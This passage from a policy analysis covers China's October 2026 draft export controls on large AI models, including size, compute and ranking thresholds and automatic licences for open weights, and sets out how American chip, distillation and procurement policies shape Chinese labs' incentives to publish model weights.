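The exporter has to state who will receive the technology, which country it is going to, what it is for and how much the export is worth. A lab posting weights on Hugging Face could only answer that they are going to anyone, in any country, for any purpose, and that the export is worth nothing. The information MOFCOM lists doesn't include the model itself or any safety tests, so officials learn from a registration that a release is coming but very little about how dangerous the model is.

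Registration also isn't a licence. Exporters submit information and decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and the announcement sets no grounds for refusal. For now, this applies even to technologies the ministries want to prohibit. A company could in principle register such an export and go ahead, though this would alert the ministry to a deal it plans to ban.

| What a lab does with a restricted model | Since 16 October 2026 | If the ministries adopt the draft |
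|---|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers through an API or app | Not among the listed cases | No export licence needed |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Register first | Automatic licence |
| Runs it on the lab's own cloud abroad | Register if this involves licensing or transferring the technology | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Register first | Licence, with no general promise of automatic approval |

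### Three tests for a large model

Under the draft, a large model would count as restricted technology if it met any one of three criteria: 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, 2 trillion parameters, or a ranking among the world's top ten models.

California's law on frontier AI uses the same compute limit, so the Chinese ministries didn't choose an unusual number. But it sits very high for the sparse models that Chinese labs build. Take a model with 50 billion active parameters that learns from 40 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb gives

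6 × 50 billion × 40 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is about an eighth of the limit. The model might still have 2.5 trillion parameters in total, and it would then be restricted technology because of its size.

The table compares this example with two real models and an invented dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Alibaba gives the figure of 95 billion active parameters for Qwen3.8-Max, but the 40 trillion tokens are an assumption.

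| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Neither |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | 40 trillion (assumed) | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | Parameters |
| Invented sparse model | 2.5 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Parameters |
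| Invented dense model | 500 billion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Compute |

Qwen3.8-Max would have needed about 175 trillion training tokens to reach the compute limit, nearly twelve times as many as V3 was trained on. The exact number it was trained on therefore hardly matters to the conclusion that it stayed below the limit.

The simple formula leaves out some of the computing used in training. Labs also train reasoning models by having them attempt problems and learn from the results, and they seldom publish how much computing this takes. Some also train extra models while developing the main one, as MiniMax did for M4. A regulator who counted all of this would get a higher total than one who counted only the main training run.

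The size test is easier to apply, because a lab can't hide the parameter count of a model it publishes. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) lists this test first in its summary of the draft. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max all exceed 2 trillion parameters. If most leading Chinese models grow to 5–8 trillion parameters next year, as one analyst expects, nearly every flagship will exceed the limit.

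The size limit is the one that matters for Chinese labs, because even those models might stay below 10²⁶ FLOP. If they are as sparse as Qwen3.8-Max, which uses about 4 per cent of its parameters at a time, they would have roughly 200 to 320 billion active parameters, and training them on 40 trillion tokens would take between 4.8 × 10²⁵ and 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A lab could avoid that limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but a good enough model would still be restricted because of its rank. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) gives the ranking test as much prominence as 财新网 gives size. The ranking test is the only one of the three that follows the frontier without anyone revising it.

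The top-ten criterion is also the least stable. In August, Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3 scored higher, so both would have met it. Whether MiniMax M4 was in the top ten in December would depend on which index officials used and whether they counted several versions of Claude or GPT separately. If a lab waited a few months to publish a model, the model might drop out of the top ten without changing.

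A new model has no public rank until customers and testers have tried it. But the labs tend to open the API first, so a model will usually have a score by the time its weights are ready for release.

### Training data and agents

The ministries would prohibit the export of some models regardless of size. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists among these any large model that was trained on China's "core data" and provides services. Core data is the most strictly protected class of data under Chinese law and includes data related to national security and critical parts of the economy.

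A lab that trains on web pages and books probably has no core data. One that also works for ministries, power companies or the defence industry is more likely to have some. Training spreads what a model learns across its weights, so the lab couldn't reliably remove the data afterwards. Training a separate model for such clients and never publishing it would be much safer. The lab would then be withholding a model, but probably not one it had planned to release.

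The ministries would also prohibit exports of high-performance agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks) that are specially or mainly for critical information infrastructure, the defence industry or core government work. This depends on the agent's purpose, so an ordinary coding agent wouldn't be covered just because an engineer at a power station used it.

The spokesperson said a company would not need an export licence to sell foreigners access to a restricted model through an API, an app or a website, or to put lightweight versions on devices abroad. This assurance covered only large models in the restricted class, so a lab whose model fell under one of the prohibited items couldn't rely on it.

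### An automatic licence to publish

The proposed controls would exempt AI technology that is already in the public domain through open release or academic papers. Anyone could therefore still copy Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, even though both have more than 2 trillion parameters. The exemption would not cover a new model, because its weights aren't public until the lab releases them.

For new models, the spokesperson said that exporting AI technology by open-sourcing it would qualify for "automatic licences and other facilitation measures". The spokesperson described the result as "basically" 即报即出, roughly "export as soon as you file". This would spare labs the two reviews of up to 45 working days that exporters of restricted technology normally face.

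The promise also shows that the ministry now clearly considers posting free weights to be an export. The older regulations left this to lawyers to interpret, and it matters because a lab needs an export licence to post weights only if doing so counts as an export.

Chinese trade law has long used automatic licences to track certain goods that anyone may import or export. The ministries are now proposing them for restricted technology, which officials can refuse to let a company export. An automatic licence requires about the same effort from a lab in both cases, but a lab that loses it for a restricted technology has to use the ordinary procedure, in which officials decide whether to allow the export.

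The draft rules would make it easier to publish a model openly than to give it privately to one foreign company. If Alibaba wanted to install Qwen4-Max on a Brazilian bank's servers, it would need a licence. The spokesperson promised automatic licences for overseas deployment only where the risk is relatively controllable, such as on a company's own cloud. But if Alibaba posted the weights on Hugging Face, it would get an automatic licence, and the bank could download the model from there.

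The rule makes more sense as industrial policy, since a published model spreads Chinese technology widely without giving one foreign company an advantage over the rest. It is a strange way to keep dangerous models from people who might misuse them, because Alibaba knows who the bank is and could put conditions in a contract. The rule also gives labs a new reason to publish. Moonshot has been discussing revenue-sharing agreements for American cloud companies to host Kimi, and supplying a model that is already public would be easier than getting permission for each private copy.

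Much would then depend on which licences officials accept as open source. The MIT License would surely qualify. Licences that ban commercial use or require large hosting companies to pay royalties are less certain to qualify. If the ministry accepted only permissive terms, it would push labs away from the licences most likely to earn them money.

The spokesperson also offered automatic licences for several activities that help labs short of chips, including computing centres that Chinese companies build and run abroad, the manufacture of Chinese-designed chips in foreign factories, and joint research that uses foreign resources. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which Beijing wants to share AI with developing countries, would get extra help with the technology they need to build their own capacity. This could be useful for private transfers, but it makes no difference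 to open weights, which non-members can also download.

Chen Bing's three-tier proposal would have required a security assessment for frontier technology and a filing for basic tools. Under the draft, a lab that openly released one of the world's ten best models would only have to do something close to that filing. The ministry's spokesperson used the scholars' vocabulary, speaking of "tiered and categorised management", but the ministry has put open release in a much more lenient tier than Chen did.

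### Could the ban on malicious code cover a general model?

Two items on the draft list concern hacking. The draft would restrict AI-assisted technology for discovering vulnerabilities, so a lab that published it could get an automatic licence. The draft would prohibit AI-driven technology for generating malicious code and mutating it so that security software no longer recognises it.

Prohibited technologies may not leave China "under any circumstances", according to CSET's notes on its translation of the 2025 catalogue. If the item on malicious code covered a lab's flagship model, the promise of an automatic licence would not help the lab export it.

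A strong general model such as GLM-5.3 can do both kinds of work. Read literally, "technology for generating malicious code" describes the weights of almost any good coding model, at least once someone has trained away its refusals. The ministry's stated fear that non-state actors could get such technology supports this reading, since the simplest way for them to get it is a free download.

But the literal reading is implausibly broad. The item's title contains no size limit, so it would cover small models as well as flagships, and hardly any lab could publish a model that writes code. The spokesperson also said that most AI technology would remain free to export and offered automatic licences for open release, neither of which would make sense under such a broad ban. The ministries also gave large models a separate entry with three tests, which would have little purpose if the ban on malicious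 code already covered those models.

The spokesperson's longer explanation adds the word "autonomously" to the item's description, which further suggests that the item means a system built to write and alter attack code by itself. This seems the better reading. Under it, a lab could publish a general model that happens to be able to write malware, but not a version specially trained to do so.

A model like GLM-5.3 falls between these cases, because further training seems to have made it much better at hacking, but Z.ai also sells it for ordinary work. The draft doesn't cover its weights because they are already public. If another lab built such a model next year, an official could argue that the lab had built the prohibited technology and put it inside a general model. The lab would have to decide for itself whether this was true before publishing, and could face criminal charges if it got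 this wrong.

The easiest way for a lab to avoid the controls is to leave attack skills out of a model's training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba with Qwen4-Max. Nobody can show that the draft caused either decision, and because large models take months to train, both decisions may predate it. But the ministries consulted the main companies before issuing the draft, so the labs may well have known what was coming.

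Proponents of the security view should pay more attention to the ban on malicious code than to the three tests for large models. If a published model caused a disaster, officials could announce that the ban covered the next model. They wouldn't have to amend the catalogue, and they could present the decision as an interpretation of a rule already published.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the new procedure. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described this as state approval, but the headline of IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) says the companies had smoothly completed registration formalities. The Chinese wording fits the announcement better, since the interim rule requires registration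 and doesn't mention approval.

The ministries published the announcement on a Friday afternoon, and the report came out the following Thursday, so registration took the two companies at most about four working days. An ordinary licence can take much longer.

A journalist at 财联社 learned that MiniMax had registered some recent models and some unreleased ones, for both open publication and licensing abroad. M4, launched about six weeks later, may be one of the models that were then unreleased. If so, the registration rule doesn't explain the wait for M4's weights. MiniMax's filing also suggests that a lab can register several releases in advance, before anyone outside the company has tested the models.

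On the day of Yuyuan Tantian's report, a Guangdong news site published an explainer on the "Chinese AI ban", putting the phrase in quotation marks. Yuyuan Tantian offered reassurance that AI companies could carry on with "their commercialization efforts as usual", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*. The next day, the account added that internet users abroad were urging more Chinese labs to follow.

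People in the industry told 财联社 much the same. An analyst at a large brokerage said that foreign customers had been holding back because they were unsure whether Chinese models complied with the rules, and that a working procedure should increase their trust. The founder of a startup that sells to foreign businesses said that small companies had been cautious because they had to guess where the limits were. Both stand to gain if foreigners feel reassured, but the founder has a point, because a company can plan its products more easily if it knows that a model under 2 trillion parameters is probably safe.

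The two successful registrations are weak evidence of how officials would treat a difficult case. State media chose to publicise both, and probably would not have publicised one that the ministry had held up. Neither report suggests that officials examined the models.

### An end to large open models, or a permission that officials can refuse

The draft would restrict new AI models above 2 trillion parameters, but it includes a promise to let labs publish them. The main text of the announcement exempts AI technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for some biomedical technology, but leaves the details for AI to an annex. *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the English report from the state news agency Xinhua, follows the same pattern. A foreign reader could easily learn of the restriction, miss the promise,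 and conclude that the draft would end large open models.

Given that promise, it is hard to read the draft as an attempt to stop the open release of frontier models, because it makes open release easier than a private sale. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* reported that some observers had warned in July that curbs on foreign access could severely limit the world's supply of affordable models. The October draft would not do that as long as the ministries keep their promise.

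More worryingly, officials could later end automatic approval if they became alarmed, and consider each release separately, using their existing power to refuse licences. Before the draft, a lab could publish a very large model without asking the commerce ministry, and officials who objected would have had to find another legal basis or lean on the company informally. Once the draft is law, publishing such a model without a licence would be an offence.

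The change could also be less visible than a ban, because the phrases "basically" and "other facilitation measures" leave room for exceptions. The ministry might ask one lab for a safety report, or take three weeks to process a filing that normally takes a day. The lab would probably describe the delay as its own decision, so outsiders might never learn the real reason.

That doesn't make a refusal likely. The ministry has said publicly that it wants to support open source, and companies and foreign governments would notice if it stopped doing so. Even if officials never refuse anybody, automatic licensing gives them advance notice of every large release, which they value. Until October, they may have learned about some models from the press. What the draft currently permits fits the durability view, but the draft also gives officials the tool that, on the security view, they will one day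 want.

The draft would not stop labs from closing models for commercial reasons. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model on 16 November, although it could have registered and published the weights. The draft would suit a lab that puts profit first, because selling access through an API needs no licence.

### After the comment period

The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November 2026. The list remains a proposal until they adopt a revised catalogue, and the registration duty lasts until the new catalogue takes effect. There is no deadline for that. Earlier revisions took about six months to two years to go from draft to rule. The ministries may need less time to settle the text this time because they had already consulted the largest companies.

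The interim rule hasn't stopped large releases. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November. If that model is about as large as Kimi K3, it is well over the parameter limit, and Moonshot should have registered it first.

The ministries could still change the limits before they adopt the list. Raising the size limit to 10 trillion parameters would free even the models analysts expect next year from the controls, except those in the world's top ten. Requiring a safety assessment before an automatic licence would matter far more, because labs would then need somebody else's judgement before they could publish. The ministries could add this requirement without changing any of the three tests.

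## How American policy changes the incentive to publish

So far, American restrictions have probably given Chinese labs more reason to publish their models than to close them. The restrictions make it harder for the labs to serve foreign customers from their own machines and make American suppliers look less dependable. But they also slow the labs down, and a lab that releases fewer models has to earn more from each one.

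### The June order on Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the Trump administration cut foreign nationals off from Fable and Mythos, worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse American models, according to The Straits Times. By July it had lifted the controls on Fable but still restricted Mythos.

In June, China's commerce ministry was also talking with Chinese labs about limiting foreign access to their models. Hsiao (2026), in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls*, wrote that such limits would mirror Washington's. The American order made them easier to defend, but Chinese officials' fear of Mythos could explain the talks just as well. The October draft also has little in common with the order. Washington cut off access to models whose weights were already private, whereas Beijing proposed to license weights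 and not restrict foreign API customers.

The United States has dropped its export category for model weights. The Biden administration created the category in January 2025, and Trump's Commerce Department said in May that year that it wouldn't enforce the underlying rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the department formally deleted the category in November 2026, a month after China proposed licences for weights.

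American labs now have a voluntary arrangement to give the authorities access to frontier models 30 days before release, according to *AI Confusion*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. A similar arrangement in China would delay open releases without stopping them. Moonshot would have had to wait 30 days instead of 11 to release Kimi K3 openly, unless it had given officials the model before launch.

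The order also gave Chinese open models a selling point, even in allied countries, whose citizens it covered too. For the customers Anthropic lost, open weights were a safer choice than a closed Chinese model, because Beijing was considering curbs as well and customers could keep weights they had downloaded. CEPA reports that startups in the United States and Europe are moving to Chinese models. Price is probably a large part of the reason, since K3 costs half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

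### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese labs have been able to use Nvidia's best chips by renting time in data centres outside China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later (BIS, 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for some American companies.

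"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 has a rating of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast. With 760 of them, training would have taken about five months. Qwen3.8-Max needed about seven times as much computing, by the estimate given earlier, so training it on 760 chips would take nearly three years. A lab can't get round the limit by linking several sites, because networked data centres count as one. Centres that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

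The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing.

The chip shortage already gave labs a reason to publish, and the rule adds another. It limits computing provided to or for Chinese companies, so an American cloud company can still run Kimi for American customers on as many chips as it likes. A host that shares revenue with Moonshot might count as running its chips "for" Moonshot, but one that has only downloaded the weights faces less legal risk. Beijing's draft also favours publication over private installation abroad, so the two governments have made publishing the simplest way to get a Chinese model onto Nvidia chips in other countries.

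Several analysts think earlier chip controls had a similar effect. Cheung and Wang call Chinese support for open weights a deliberate response to a deficit in computing power, which leading Chinese AI founders estimate leaves the country about two years behind. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the American research firm Rhodium Group, also attributes China's focus on cheap open models largely to the controls. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, goes further and suggests that the controls forced China to build a cheaper, open set of technologies "and then give it away".

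A shortage of chips seems to encourage open release mainly at labs that also need attention. Alibaba has faced the same American chip controls as Moonshot but has withheld nearly all its Max models.

A worse shortage could also push labs the other way, toward delaying the release of their weights. If Moonshot launched one major model a year instead of two, each would have to bring in about twice as much to support the same spending. Its Chinese rivals would be slower too, so a good model would keep its lead for longer. Moonshot could then sell K4, say, only through its API for three months and still release the weights nine months before the next model. With six months between models, a three-month wait would take up half of K4's time as the flagship.

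How severe the shortage becomes depends on enforcement and on China's own chip production. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates how many times more computing power the United States will have than Chinese companies can use.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows quickly | 2030, if it grows slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs rent chips through American cloud companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
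| Strict enforcement of chip and rental controls | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

If the ratio falls to 3, Chinese labs will have far more capacity to serve paying customers, and a lab with a clear lead over its open rivals will have more reason to close its best model. At 17, most labs would have little capacity to sell, so they would probably keep publishing, but their models would be further from the frontier. American officials who want fewer powerful open models from China might therefore achieve that through strict controls, even if no Chinese lab changed its policy. Rhodium expects Washington to adopt a muddled policy between these two cases, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

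### Distillation

A developer can improve a model by sending many questions to a stronger one and training on the answers. This method, called distillation, is usually much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek allows anyone to distill R1, while OpenAI and Anthropic try to stop competitors from distilling their models.

In April 2026 the Trump administration accused Chinese entities of running industrial-scale campaigns to steal American AI systems, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that the House Select Committee on China made a similar accusation that month. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would punish foreign companies for such theft, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction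 Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*.

The American labs' own defences may already be having more effect than anything Washington has done. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. An anonymous source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and that the new chip rule could push the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. This is only one person's account, and big training projects often run late anyway. The delay also doesn't show that Z.ai is withholding the model, though outsiders can have trouble telling the difference.

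On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If American pressure leads more labs to build smaller models as their flagships, fewer flagships will exceed the 2-trillion-parameter limit in Beijing's draft, though they could still meet one of the draft's other two tests.

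*Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists low training costs, achieved through distillation and efficient design, among five reasons for China's open releases. If that is right, stopping distillation should make open releases harder to afford. But a lab has already spent the money on training when it decides whether to publish the weights, so the cost affects that decision only if the lab is running out of cash and needs more revenue to train its next model. Most of the startups have raised money recently and aren't in that position yet.

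American policy also has a more direct effect on L, the later profit a lab loses when rivals learn from its model. If Chinese labs can no longer learn from Claude or GPT, the best model left to learn from is the strongest open Chinese one. Its developer can't block them, because they can run the weights on their own machines and collect as many answers as they like. Moonshot would therefore help Z.ai and Alibaba more by publishing a model than it does now. Liang Wenfeng says he would be happy to help DeepSeek's competitors, but a lab with public shareholders might not be.

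American penalties alone probably wouldn't make a lab close its models. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company, but Z.ai has kept publishing its flagship models. Many American companies oppose broad penalties. CEPA's *America’s AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* describes a joint letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 others rejected a ban on open weights and asked policymakers not to treat distillation in general as theft. OpenAI signed a few days later, although it is trying to stop others from distilling its models.

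### Federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. Their report compares the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They also want products to come with a list of their AI components, because companies can rename and adapt a downloaded model until nobody knows where it came from.

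These are recommendations, but the government has already acted on a smaller scale. In October the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies. *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) also reports that a bill by the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, would extend the ban to every AI model from a "foreign adversary".

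A contractor that runs Kimi on its own servers usually pays Moonshot nothing, so losing that user costs Moonshot little money now. But it reduces B, the benefits of a large audience, such as reputation and future business. That loss could grow if contractors dropped Chinese models everywhere for simplicity, or if Microsoft and Amazon became reluctant to host models their government customers couldn't use.

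American suspicion of China that stops short of a ban encourages Chinese labs to publish their weights. An American company that would never send its data to a server in China may still be willing to run a Chinese model on its own servers. A lab can reach such customers only by publishing its weights, so it gains nothing from them by closing the model. This incentive disappears if Washington bans Chinese models wherever they run.

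Lawfare reports that Chinese open models went from less than 2 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that usage probably has nothing to do with federal contracts, but other governments could follow Washington. The House report describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October by an attacker who reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If America's allies adopted similar bans, Chinese labs would lose many of the foreign users whom open release is supposed to attract.

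The bans might also lead China to concentrate on countries that don't have them. The House report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who want to combine "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", so that users come to depend on Chinese technology. The chairmen picked that quotation to support a ban, and it isn't a statement of government policy. But if Beijing lost the American market, it would have more reason to court countries that worry about being cut off by the United States.

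American companies are lobbying against broad restrictions. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported in July that the largest technology companies opposed them. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance made that request on 2 December, arguing that open models reduce costs.

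The chairmen's proposal for an American open-weight programme could do more than the ban to keep Chinese labs releasing their models openly. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that America's focus on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to make safer open models a national priority. If the programme succeeded, a Chinese lab that stopped publishing would lose developers to a free American model as well as to its open rivals at home.

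### Could the two governments agree to withhold?

Trump received Xi in Washington on 24 September 2026. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confirmed beforehand that they would discuss AI. Trump left to meet Xi again in Shenzhen in November, a few days after his administration issued the chip rule. The Washington meeting didn't stop open releases, whatever the leaders said there about AI. Three weeks after that meeting, Beijing promised automatic licences for open releases, and by late November Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro.

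The United States and China could still agree to withhold some models, such as those that would make it much easier to build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Both governments have reason to fear criminals with such a model, and neither would want to restrain its own labs while the other country's labs kept publishing.

China would give up more by promising to withhold its strongest models, however, because Chinese startups rely on publishing theirs, while the leading American labs already keep theirs closed. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to American chips or to a model like Mythos for defending its networks. Washington could also offer to slow its own labs. Rhodium describes an argument, associated with Anthropic and advocates of strict controls, that the United States can safely slow frontier development only if China slows down too. Its proponents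 use this to argue for tighter chip controls, but it would also be a reason to negotiate.

Some Chinese labs might welcome such a deal. If no lab in either country could release models openly above a certain capability level, labs with models above that level could charge more for them without worrying that a competitor would give away an equivalent. They could then keep their models closed for commercial reasons even if the agreement collapsed.

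Beijing would soon have the legal means to carry out its side of an agreement, because its October draft would let it stop granting automatic licences for the models. Washington has just deleted its export category for model weights and would need new powers over companies such as Meta, many of which have signed the letter against a ban. Labs in other countries could also publish unless their governments joined the agreement.

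The American and Chinese governments could easily verify a mutual promise not to publish models, since anyone can see what is posted on Hugging Face. A promise not to train them would be much harder to verify. But neither government could undo a release that broke the promise not to publish.
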